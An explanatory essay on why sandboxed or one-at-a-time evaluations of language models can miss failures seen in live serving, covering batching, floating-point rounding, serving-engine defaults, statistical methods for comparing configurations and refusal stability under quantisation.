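# Whether sandboxed or serialised evaluations miss failures that appear in deployment

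## How a test run differs from a live service

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using estimates of how probable each possible next fragment is. Before release, the developer's staff and often outside evaluators test the model. An evaluation is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the model's output, and developers rely on the scores when deciding whether to release the model and with which safeguards. After release, the model runs in a live service, which is the whole system that answers real users, including its hardware, software, routing and safeguards.

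The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, can be identical in a test and a live service, but much of what surrounds them differs. A test tends to involve fewer requests and known hardware. If the model acts as an agent that runs programs and uses tools, the test usually puts it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the evaluators build. A live service handles many users at once, on whatever machine has capacity. Some failures might occur only under those busier conditions, depending on what causes them, and a test without those conditions would then pass a model that fails in use.

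### One request through a live service

When a user sends a question to a chat service, a server splits the text into tokens, the fragments of a few characters each that the model works with. Large services run several copies of a model, so the server must also pick a copy. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the code of vLLM, a popular serving engine (the software that loads a model and generates its output), as it stood in August 2025. For each copy, vLLM multiplied the number of waiting requests by four and added the number already running, then sent the new request to the copy with the lowest total. Other users' requests therefore affected which copy handled a new one.

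A live service may also run on different kinds of machine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a service that runs Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them. The service's routing is also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first one.

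The request joins a queue at the chosen copy of the model. In each step, the engine runs the model over a group of requests together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages in processing a request. During prefill, the engine processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores the intermediate results for reuse and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one more token per step. Grouping requests is efficient because the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory even to produce a single token, and up to a point it can use the same read to produce tokens for many users. The batch size is the number of requests the hardware processes together in one step.

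In the simplest arrangement, the engine assembles a batch of requests and runs it until every answer is complete. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, contrasts this with continuous batching, a method from a 2022 serving system called Orca, in which the engine can add new requests and remove finished ones after each step. A user's question might share its first step with seven other requests, a later step with thirty and its last with two. The batch size depends on the load on the service, and the user can't control or see it.

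Other shortcuts can also make the computation for the same prompt somewhat different, depending on what else the engine is processing or has recently processed. An engine can split a long prompt into chunks and process them alongside other users' decode steps. It can also store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM does it by default, in blocks of 16 tokens.

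At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the engine chooses one token. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. Otherwise the engine draws at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortened list. Anthropic, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Some engines also save time by guessing several tokens ahead with a method that takes less compute, and the large model then accepts or rejects the guesses. Gordic notes that the accept-or-reject rule leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged in theory.

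Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice early on can change everything after it. Generation ends when the model produces an end marker, the answer reaches a length limit, or the text contains a preset stop string.

An agent adds another stage, because the model's output may be a tool call, which is structured text that the surrounding software acts on by running a command, doing a search or changing a database. The result comes back as new text, and the request rejoins the queue, quite possibly in a batch of a different size. In the meantime, other agents or people may have changed the file or database the agent is using.

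### One item through an evaluation

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a fairly typical example of how a test run works. In UK AISI's guide, an evaluation starts with a dataset of labelled samples, each with an input and a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. A solver obtains the model's answer and a scorer compares it with the target. If the task requires running code, Inspect can provide a container where agents, tools and scorers run their commands. In NVIDIA's documentation, the full cycle for an agent benchmark is to put the starting files into the sandbox, let the agent work there, run the checks in the same sandbox, and then release it.

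Some test runs differ from a live service more than others. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) describes a tightly controlled experiment that compared five serving engines and a reference implementation on open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. The experiment used a single NVIDIA H100 chip, one container and greedy decoding, with a batch size of one so that batching would not affect the results. This is the right design for isolating the engine's effect, but it removes the router, the other users and the changing batch. The paper lists production concurrency, batching regimes and hardware changes among its limitations.

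Most evaluators are less strict, if Inspect's defaults are any guide. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect starts with 20 concurrent requests per model and increases towards 100 as long as the provider keeps up. Requests sent to the developer's public interface can pass through the same routing and batching as everyone else's. If the evaluators run their own copy of the model instead, the batch contains only test prompts, and its size depends on the test's settings. In Gordic's introductory example, for instance, vLLM receives a list of prompts at the start, and no more can be added during the run.

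Test results can depend on how the test software limits answer length and handles retries. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the length limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The short limit made the model look worse than it was, but a limit can also hide failures. If a model tends to go wrong after several thousand tokens, a test that stops at 1,024 will miss those failures. Retries can hide failures too. By default, Inspect retries a call indefinitely after a server error or a timeout, so the score counts only the attempt that eventually worked, while a user of the live service might see an error message.

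### Three meanings of "serialised"

A serialised test runs requests, agents or arithmetic operations one at a time. The word "serialised" causes confusion because it can refer to any of these.

A test that runs one request at a time never puts two prompts into the same batch. Pape and colleagues ran their experiment this way. Inspect runs many samples at once by default, and UK AISI's *Parallelism* describes this as the basic design of the software.

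When an evaluation runs one agent at a time, each agent has its environment to itself, even if a hundred others are running in their own containers. This is common practice. Sandboxes in Inspect often belong to a single sample, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on that runs them on cloud providers, also gives each sample its own. One reason, described in NVIDIA's documentation, is that containers sharing the host machine's network collide if they all use port 3000, so NVIDIA gives each container its own network address. This separation is sound engineering because it keeps one test from affecting another's result. But two agents working in one company's shared systems may have no such separation, and a test that isolates every agent cannot show how they affect each other.

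In the remaining sense, the chip performs its arithmetic in a fixed order whatever else is going on. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. Zhao and colleagues call a kernel batch-invariant if it gives the same result for a request regardless of the rest of the batch. The SGLang serving engine has a mode built on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduces the mode and notes that SGLang's ordinary output can vary even at temperature zero.

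In practice, a system can have some of these properties without the others. An Inspect run with default settings overlaps its requests, usually isolates its agents, and leaves the order of arithmetic to the serving engine. An engine that fixes the order of arithmetic can serve many users at once and still give each user the same answer as if their request had run alone. Readers therefore need to know more than that "the evaluation was serialised" to tell which failures it could have caught.

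### Number formats and the order of addition

The order of arithmetic has to be kept the same because a chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order may give a different sum.

Chips store most numbers in a model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale and therefore the range of numbers the format can express, and the remaining bits, called the fraction or mantissa, set the precision. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 each, which halves the memory, but both are less precise than FP32. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32, while FP16 has a narrower range but more precision than BF16. BF16 is a common choice for running models, and Anthropic computes Claude's next-token probabilities in it.

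Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the consequence with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose true sum is 1.0043. In BF16 the spacing just above 1 is 0.0078, so the nearest available values are 1.0 and 1.0078, with a midpoint of 1.0039. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 to that gives 1.0043, which is above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because 1.0016 rounds down to 1.0 and then 1.0027 does too. The table adds the other formats, and the FP16 results follow from the same rounding rule.

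| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Small numbers first | Each added to 1.0 in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

FP32 makes the problem much smaller but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last bits of the result, even in FP32.

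Producing one token takes an enormous number of such sums. The chip divides them among its processors, and changing the batch size can change how it divides them. The results can then differ in their last digits, which matters when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, because a tiny shift can make the second most likely token the most likely. This is called a token flip, and the rest of the answer can differ after it.

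A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which overlapping operations finish, for example on different processors. It cannot occur if the same operations run strictly one after another. Race conditions may not explain every failure that appears only in deployment.

According to a post quoted by Willison (2025), a language model's answers vary mainly because the load on the service varies, and the batch size with it. Answers could also vary if several processors added to one running total in whatever order they arrived, but a model's typical computation usually contains no such operations.

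Real races do occur inside serving engines. Pape and colleagues found one in LMDeploy, which uses many parallel workers to find the most probable token. When two tokens tie for the highest score, LMDeploy picks one arbitrarily, whereas the standard PyTorch library always picks the one with the lower number. They found this while running one request at a time, so doing so does not rule out races inside the chip. Races between agents, as when two edit the same file and one overwrites the other's work, require more than one agent in the same environment.

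### Three ways to miss a failure

A test can miss a failure because the conditions that trigger it never occur in the test. One of the bugs in Anthropic's postmortem was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned badly wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A test that never produces those batch sizes will not reveal the bug, however many prompts it runs. Evaluators have to change the test conditions, and they need some idea of which ones to change.

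Sometimes the precondition for a fault can arise in a test, but too rarely for the sample to catch it reliably. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, independently of one another, the probability that *n* test requests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Another of Anthropic's bugs initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. At that rate, 100 requests would miss the fault 45% of the time, and a tester would need about 375 for a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 requests, far more than most test sets contain. The formula also understates the chance of missing a fault when routing is sticky, meaning that a conversation's requests keep going to the same server, because 500 messages in ten conversations are then closer to ten independent draws than to 500. Larger samples help here,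 as do samples chosen to make the fault more likely.

Finally, a failure can occur during an evaluation without affecting the score. Anthropic says its evaluations missed what users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token partway through may not spoil the final answer. Averages can also hide changes. Pape and colleagues often found that switching engines altered many more individual answers than the change in accuracy suggested, which happens when some answers turn from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The scoring rule can matter more than anything else. When Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B answers with three rules for extracting the final number, accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. These cases call for a better measure, such as a paired test, which runs the same prompts under two conditions and counts the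 prompts whose result changes.

Which of these applies depends on the test as much as on the fault. In the case of the misrouted requests, an evaluator who runs a private copy of the model has no router and so cannot encounter the problem. One who sends 100 separate requests through the public interface is only slightly more likely than not to encounter it. One who sends 1,000 will probably get about eight degraded answers. Even if all eight changed from right to wrong, a benchmark score near 90% would fall by 0.8 percentage points, less than the ordinary sampling error of a test that size.

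## Four views on what testing before release can show

Evaluators who agree that tests miss failures in these ways can still disagree about what to do. Some want to test the exact configuration that users will get. Others regard most of the differences between testing and deployment as noise that ordinary statistics can handle. Some engineers would rather remove the differences, and at least one large developer has concluded that testing has to continue in the live service.

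### Test the configuration that users will get

A test result is evidence about the serving configuration used in the test, meaning the hardware, serving engine, precision and batch settings. Anyone who applies the result to a different configuration assumes that the difference doesn't matter. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, argues that safety evaluators often make this assumption and should check it. He calls batch size a treatment variable. Like the dose in a drug trial, it might change the outcome, so the tester has to vary it or show that it has no effect.

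Kadadekar is concerned about refusals. Some harmful requests are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. A tiny numerical change makes no difference to most prompts, but it could change whether the model refuses one of these. He thinks this matters even if it happens rarely, because a model should refuse harmful requests consistently.

His remedy is "exact-stack validation", in which the tester runs each harmful prompt alone and then at the live service's batch setting, using the live service's kernels. The tester repeats this with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. If those answers change just as often, the model is unstable in general and its safety behaviour isn't especially fragile. The tester reports changes from refusal to compliance separately, because an average over all prompts could hide them.

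Refusals rarely changed in Kadadekar's experiments, which mostly used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and a manual review found that most of the apparent changes were scoring errors, such as misreading a reworded refusal. He doesn't claim that the problem is large or advise against batching. He would test quantisation (storing a model's weights in fewer bits) before batching, because its effects appear to be much larger.

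Pape and colleagues make a similar argument about serving engines. They warn of a "deployment gap" when developers check a model on a reference implementation and then serve it with a faster engine. Some of the differences they traced were unrelated to rounding, such as the Ollama engine's default penalty on repetition, which made some models worse at step-by-step reasoning. If a developer tested without that penalty and served with it, even a very large test would have measured a different system from the one users got.

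A live service rarely has one configuration to copy. Its batch size changes from step to step, and Anthropic's service runs on three kinds of chip. So testers would have to cover a range of conditions, most of which outside evaluators can't see. For hosted models, Pape and colleagues suggest recording the provider, the date, the settings and any version information the provider returns. They also suggest repeating important evaluations, since a result from one month may not hold in the next.

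### Treat small differences as noise

If many small accidents push answers in both directions, their effects mostly cancel in the average, and the evaluator's job is to work out how much variation to expect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. With *n* questions, the variance of the average score is

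(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*

Here *x* is the model's average score on a question over many attempts, so Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. *σ*² is the variance of its score on one question between attempts, and E[*σ*²] is the average of *σ*² over all questions. If the model answers every question *K* times, the E[*σ*²] term shrinks to E[*σ*²]/*K*. Var(*x*) stays the same, so after a few repeats the tester gains more by adding questions.

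Miller wrote about evaluations in general, not serving configurations. But if changes in batch size shift answers at random, repeated runs will average out that randomness too, as long as those runs cover the batch sizes that occur in the live service.

He also advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model in ordinary use answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The scores no longer vary between runs, but they describe a model that users won't encounter. The variation is also now between questions, where repeated runs can't reduce it.

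In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) apply this kind of statistics to changes in how a model runs. They accept that rounding alone changes some answers, and want to separate "(harmless) noise" from real degradation. Their method is a version of McNemar's test, a paired test from 1947 that uses only the questions whose score changes. If the two configurations are equally accurate, a change is as likely to be from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If 100 scores change, 52 getting worse is no reason for concern, but 65 is, because equally accurate configurations would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

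They tried this on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. They ran the same configuration twice, and also changed the serving engine and the number and type of GPUs. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores changed, but gains and losses roughly balanced and the test found no degradation. An 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of scores, also without a detectable loss of accuracy. Another version kept the original weights but used 8 bits for the attention computation and the stored intermediate results. It changed 9.0% of scores, but accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points and the test clearly flagged it. Counting changed scores would not have shown which of these two versions had a detectable loss of accuracy.

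Research on quantisation offers some support for treating small differences as noise. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, call 8-bit floating-point quantisation "essentially lossless", with differences often within the evaluation's margin of error. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on a model for Indian languages, compares 8-bit and BF16 versions on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference close to zero, and the report warns against reading much into the small benchmarks. It left another benchmark out of the average because the two versions failed to answer at somewhat different rates and on only partly overlapping questions. This is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but a user who gets an empty reply would count it as a failure.

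A good reply to this view is that repeated runs cannot remove a difference that always goes in the same direction. Pape and colleagues point this out about serving engines, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* makes the same point about the computing resources that a coding agent gets. The effect of those resources adds to the usual margin of error, so an evaluator who reports only that margin will be overconfident.

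Steady accuracy doesn't guarantee steady safety either. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examines 51 combinations of model and quantisation. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the worst cases used methods other than 8-bit floating point, so this doesn't refute Kurtic and colleagues' claim about accuracy, but refusals still need to be tested separately.

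I would add nothing to the statistics here except a caution about the word "harmless".

If ten harmful requests that the model used to refuse now succeed, and ten that used to succeed now fail, Kübler and colleagues' test detects no degradation, even though the model has become worse for the people harmed by the ten new successes.

### Make the computation identical

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He argues for removing the differences. The post, which Willison quotes, attributes varying answers to varying load. Many engineers had instead attributed them to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish. The post tests that assumption with a simple check, in which multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives the same result to the last bit every time.

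A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce the same answers. Users see variation because the batch changes. Engineers can remove this variation with batch-invariant kernels, but these make the service slower.

The post also argues against tolerating small discrepancies, which it calls "defeatism." Engineers who expect a little randomness may loosen the threshold on a failing check, or assume that a small mismatch between two systems isn't a real bug. The post's position appeals to evaluators because if the test and the live service should agree exactly, any disagreement on the same prompt and settings is a sign that something is wrong, and they don't need statistics to detect it.

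LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on this work, and Yuan and colleagues propose a different method, LayerCast, which is nearly as stable as FP32 and uses less memory. But batch-invariant kernels are guaranteed to give identical results only on the same kind of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a system called ReproFuse that would extend the guarantee across types of GPU by restricting the arithmetic to operations that follow a common standard. That would not be enough for a service that also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

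Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to making exact repeatability the goal, because a test that records one fixed answer per prompt can miss a harmful answer that the model gives only occasionally. They want evaluators to check instead that the distribution of answers stays stable, although they grant that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and audits.

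Their objection is strong against testing with one greedy answer per prompt, which Miller also discourages. It is weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which keep the probabilities fixed but still let the tester draw as many random answers as needed.

### Keep testing the live service

Some faults don't yet exist when the test takes place. Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic's engineers run benchmarks and safety evaluations, make spot checks and release the change to a small group. Anthropic's postmortem describes three bugs that got past these precautions. One of them, the routing fault, began small. About three weeks later, a routine change in how the service spread its load made it much worse. No test of the model before release could have covered that later change.

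Another bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A simpler test environment might never have produced the fault.

Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because a growing number of user complaints had prompted the investigation.

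A test in the live service finds a fault only after users are exposed to it. That may be tolerable for a modest drop in quality, but much less so for a failure that gives someone dangerous help. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit monitoring by restricting engineers' access to conversations, which made the faults harder to identify.

### Most authors hold more than one view

The postmortem combines two of these views. Anthropic concluded that it had relied "too heavily on noisy evaluations", so besides testing in production, it developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. Anthropic's study of coding agents recommends ideally using identical hardware for every run. Where that isn't practical, it suggests running public benchmarks at several times and on several days to average out the noise.

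Kadadekar uses batch-invariant kernels to diagnose changed refusals. If a change disappears when he switches them on, batch-dependent arithmetic probably caused it. Pape and colleagues ask for matched engines, repeated runs, scores for every question and a slower deterministic mode for scientific checks. They consider it impractical to remove all variation from a busy service.

Kübler and colleagues recommend that engine developers use their test to catch bugs in new code. In their experiments, a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost so much accuracy on vLLM that they suspected a fault in the engine. A spot check on another engine showed a much smaller loss. So a method for discounting noise can also find the kind of fault that worries people who want to test the served configuration.

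### What they disagree about

Much depends on the size of the numerical effect. If it changes a few answers in a hundred, equally in both directions, error bars are enough for most purposes. Yuan and colleagues found much larger swings in the accuracy of reasoning models, whose answers are long, so an early change to one token can affect more of the text.

A small effect on accuracy could still matter if it extends to safety behaviour. Kadadekar looks at individual refusals, while Kübler and colleagues look at average scores, so they could both be right about their own measurements. Evaluators need to know how often a refusal changes, in which direction, and whether larger models behave like the small ones in Kadadekar's experiments.

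Making computation identical in testing and deployment slows the live service, so the benefit has to be worth the lost speed. Using a deterministic mode only for tests would avoid that slowdown, but the tests would then run different kernels from the live service, which is the mismatch evaluators wanted to remove.

People also disagree about which failures require concurrency. Races between agents clearly do. But an evaluator who knows a certain batch size triggers a bug can create that batch in a small test, without thousands of real users. The more faults evaluators can trigger this way, the more a well-designed test can reveal before release.

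For agents, the sandbox can also alter the task. Anthropic's study of coding agents found that some agents begin by installing large software packages, which works only with plenty of memory. A score from a sandbox with limited resources may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent would perform on a company's well-equipped servers, where it might succeed at things, including harmful things, that it could not do in the test.

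Finally, Anthropic's experience suggests that better tests before release could have caught some of the known faults, since its more sensitive evaluations can distinguish broken implementations from working ones. However, no test that bypassed the real router could have caught the routing fault.

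## How batch size, precision and serving software change a model's answers

Whether evaluators can treat serving differences as noise depends partly on how much answers change when the weights and prompt stay the same. Several groups have measured this on open models, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Individual answers often change, especially long ones, but average scores usually change little unless the benchmark is very small or the serving engine adds to the prompt or the decoding procedure.

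### From a larger batch to a different answer

Suppose a user sends a service the same question twice with greedy decoding, once at night when few others are using the service and once at midday. The midday request is batched with many more requests at each step, so a kernel may split a long sum differently. The sum can then differ in its last digits, even though the numbers being added are the same.

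Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the low-level instructions of common kernels on an NVIDIA A100 chip. They found that most kernels do their internal arithmetic in FP32, even when the model runs in BF16. Except in attention kernels, almost all the numerical error arises when a kernel rounds its final result to 16 bits for the next one to read. This rounding usually removes a difference in the last FP32 digits. But if a value is close to the midpoint between two neighbouring BF16 numbers, a tiny difference decides which way it rounds, and the next kernel receives a number that is off by a whole BF16 step.

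A model has dozens of layers, and each passes its errors on to the next. Errors also persist in the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model reads at every later step. Zhu and colleagues found that the accumulated error in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, grew roughly exponentially with depth.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when the chosen token changes. Suppose token *a* has the top score, *z*(*a*), in one configuration, and *b* is some other token with score *z*(*b*). In a second configuration the two scores change by Δ(*a*) and Δ(*b*). Then *b* overtakes *a* if and only if

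Δ(*b*) − Δ(*a*) > *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

Most numerical errors do no harm, because a change that raises the scores of the top two candidate tokens equally has no effect, and a small change can't overturn a wide lead. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between BF16 and FP16 typically changed a score by about 0.026. Du and colleagues gave this model 100 school mathematics problems in each format, and its answers differed on 59. In 30 of those 59, the top two scores were exactly tied at the step where the answers first differed. At comparable steps in the answers that stayed the same, the median lead was about 5.9.

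Exact ties are common because BF16 numbers are so widely spaced. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so greedy decoding produced "have" instead. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 in the raw scores, which is the gap between adjacent BF16 numbers for scores between 16 and 32. If the scores were in that range, one rounding step was enough to remove a lead of almost six percentage points.

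After the flip, the two answers often differ only in wording, but the new wording may also lead the model to a different method, a longer answer or an arithmetic slip. Of TinyLlama's 59 changed answers, 24 differed in length, one by 236 tokens. Du and colleagues also found that digits were about eight times over-represented among the flipped tokens, which is worrying for mathematics, where a wrong digit matters more than a synonym.

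They then tested this explanation by recomputing the final scores in FP32 at steps where the lead was below 0.001, about 1% of all steps. The number of identical TinyLlama answers rose from 41 to 63 out of 100, so near-ties in the final scores account for a good part of the changes. Recomputing could not help in another 29 cases, where the lead exceeded 0.001 because the two runs had already diverged in earlier layers.

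The repair also stopped working at a batch size of eight. A busy service may well run larger batches, so errors from the earlier layers probably matter more there. Results from Zhu and colleagues point the same way. On multiple-choice medical questions, the model's choices rarely flipped while the accumulated error stayed below a threshold, and flipped much more often above it. Even 1% of the squared error that builds up in BF16 was above the threshold. They conclude that engineers would have to reduce the error in most layers, not just one or two bad ones.

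### Why load matters more than racing threads

According to Horace He, a model's answers vary because the batch changes. If so, a completely predictable system can look random to users, because they can't see the other requests in the batch.

The older explanation was that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, but their measurements don't test it. They deliberately changed the configuration between runs, and He's account also predicts differences in that case.

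A better test is to repeat a run with nothing changed. If races between threads cause the variation, the answers should still sometimes differ. Du and colleagues did this and got identical output every time within each number format. Turning on PyTorch's deterministic settings made no difference. When Verma reran the open model Qwen3-8B in an unchanged configuration, fewer than 1% of the answers changed. Both results favour He's explanation.

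Load doesn't explain the variation in every engine. Pape and colleagues ran each test with twelve random seeds at temperature zero and batch size one, where neither the seed nor the load should have any effect. Most engines got the same score all twelve times on mathematics, science and coding. But vLLM's score for a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters varied by about 2.6 percentage points either way on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. He's claim is best read as describing the main cause of variation in ordinary inference, with exceptions such as the race condition in LMDeploy's tie-breaking.

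There is little direct evidence about the effect of batch size alone. Verma sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B by itself, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and finally as one of 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of eight produced a different answer, which diverged at the 58th token. When Verma repeated the test five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in every condition. So changing the batch size can alter an answer under greedy decoding, but a test of one prompt can't show how often this happens.

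Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, may be more sensitive. In the same five conditions, gpt-oss-20b, an open model of this kind from OpenAI, gave three or four different answers. A small numerical change might send a token to a different sub-network, which would affect the output much more than a rounding error usually does. Verma did not record which sub-networks the tokens went through, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

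Batch size seems to have little effect on average accuracy, at least for short answers. Pape and colleagues repeated one of their mathematics tests with a batch size of four instead of one, using a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model. No engine's accuracy changed by more than about half a percentage point.

### Twelve configurations, one set of weights

Yuan and colleagues studied much longer answers and found much more variation. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in vLLM, including two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used twelve configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Decoding was greedy throughout, so one might expect each model to get the same score in all twelve.

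The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
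| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation (top left of this table), so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. On A100s alone, the first model's AIME'24 accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% in BF16, but was 43.3% in all six configurations in FP32.

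Some of those runs differed only in batch size. With two A100s, the model solved 14, 14 and 11 of the 30 problems at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. With four, it solved 13, 16 and 14. The scores show no obvious trend, as one would expect if changing the batch size altered the model's answers without making them consistently better or worse.

Most of the difference in standard deviation between AIME'24 and MATH500 may come from the number of problems in each. AIME'24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a standard deviation of nine points is less than three problems. If the model had an independent 45% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. With 500 problems and an 87% chance, roughly this model's accuracy on MATH500, it would be 1.5 points.

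However, the same comparison suggests that for this reasoning model in BF16, changing the GPU or batch size altered individual answers about as much as drawing new ones at random. Twelve runs allow only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the answers also support this reading. On MATH500 in BF16, 99.6% of the model's answers differed between configurations, with the first difference appearing after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32 the share was far lower, although Yuan and colleagues give it as 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.

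The two models without long reasoning also changed most of their MATH500 answers in BF16, 90% for Qwen2.5 and 78% for Llama-3.1, yet their scores were steadier. One reason is that in reasoning models, the two most likely next tokens more often have nearly equal probabilities. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, against 2,048 for the others, so a token that changed early could affect much more text. Because the limits differed, this experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

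FP16 usually reduced the variation, as one would expect from its finer spacing, but the distilled Llama model's AIME'24 scores varied more in FP16 than in BF16. AIME'24 has so few problems that this could easily be chance.

Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the top token, measured before the answers diverged, tended to vary slightly less with larger batches. They suggest that small batches involve more sequential steps in which errors can accumulate. They did not test a batch size of one, so their results provide little evidence about fully serialised evaluations, but running fewer requests at once doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to some true answer.

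For the model with the nine-point standard deviation, averaging repeated answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 removed most of the spread. Across six A100 configurations in BF16, the standard deviation of the average AIME'24 score was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 with 64. In FP32 with 64 answers it was 0.7, so BF16 was no worse than the more precise format at that sample size. This is good evidence for treating numerical differences as noise when the goal is an average score and the tester can do many runs.

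The sampled results also show that a repeatable score can be unrepresentative. In FP32, greedy decoding scored 43.3% every time, while sampling averaged 53% to 56%. A tester who relied on the greedy score would have understated the model's usual performance with sampling by about ten points.

### Five engines and a missing sixteen points

Changing the serving engine can alter more than the order in which numbers are added. Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran all five models in FP16, one request at a time. The largest difference in accuracy, 16.6 percentage points, was on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The distilled Qwen model that varied most in Yuan and colleagues' experiment scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on Ollama. Its final answers on Ollama differed from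 those on the reference for 27% of the problems.

Much of this variation has little to do with rounding. By default, Ollama applies a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This is a problem for calculations that have to reuse the same numbers. Ollama also adds a start-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the tester has already formatted it. LMDeploy adds the marker for this model too. The researchers removed each default separately and reran the test.

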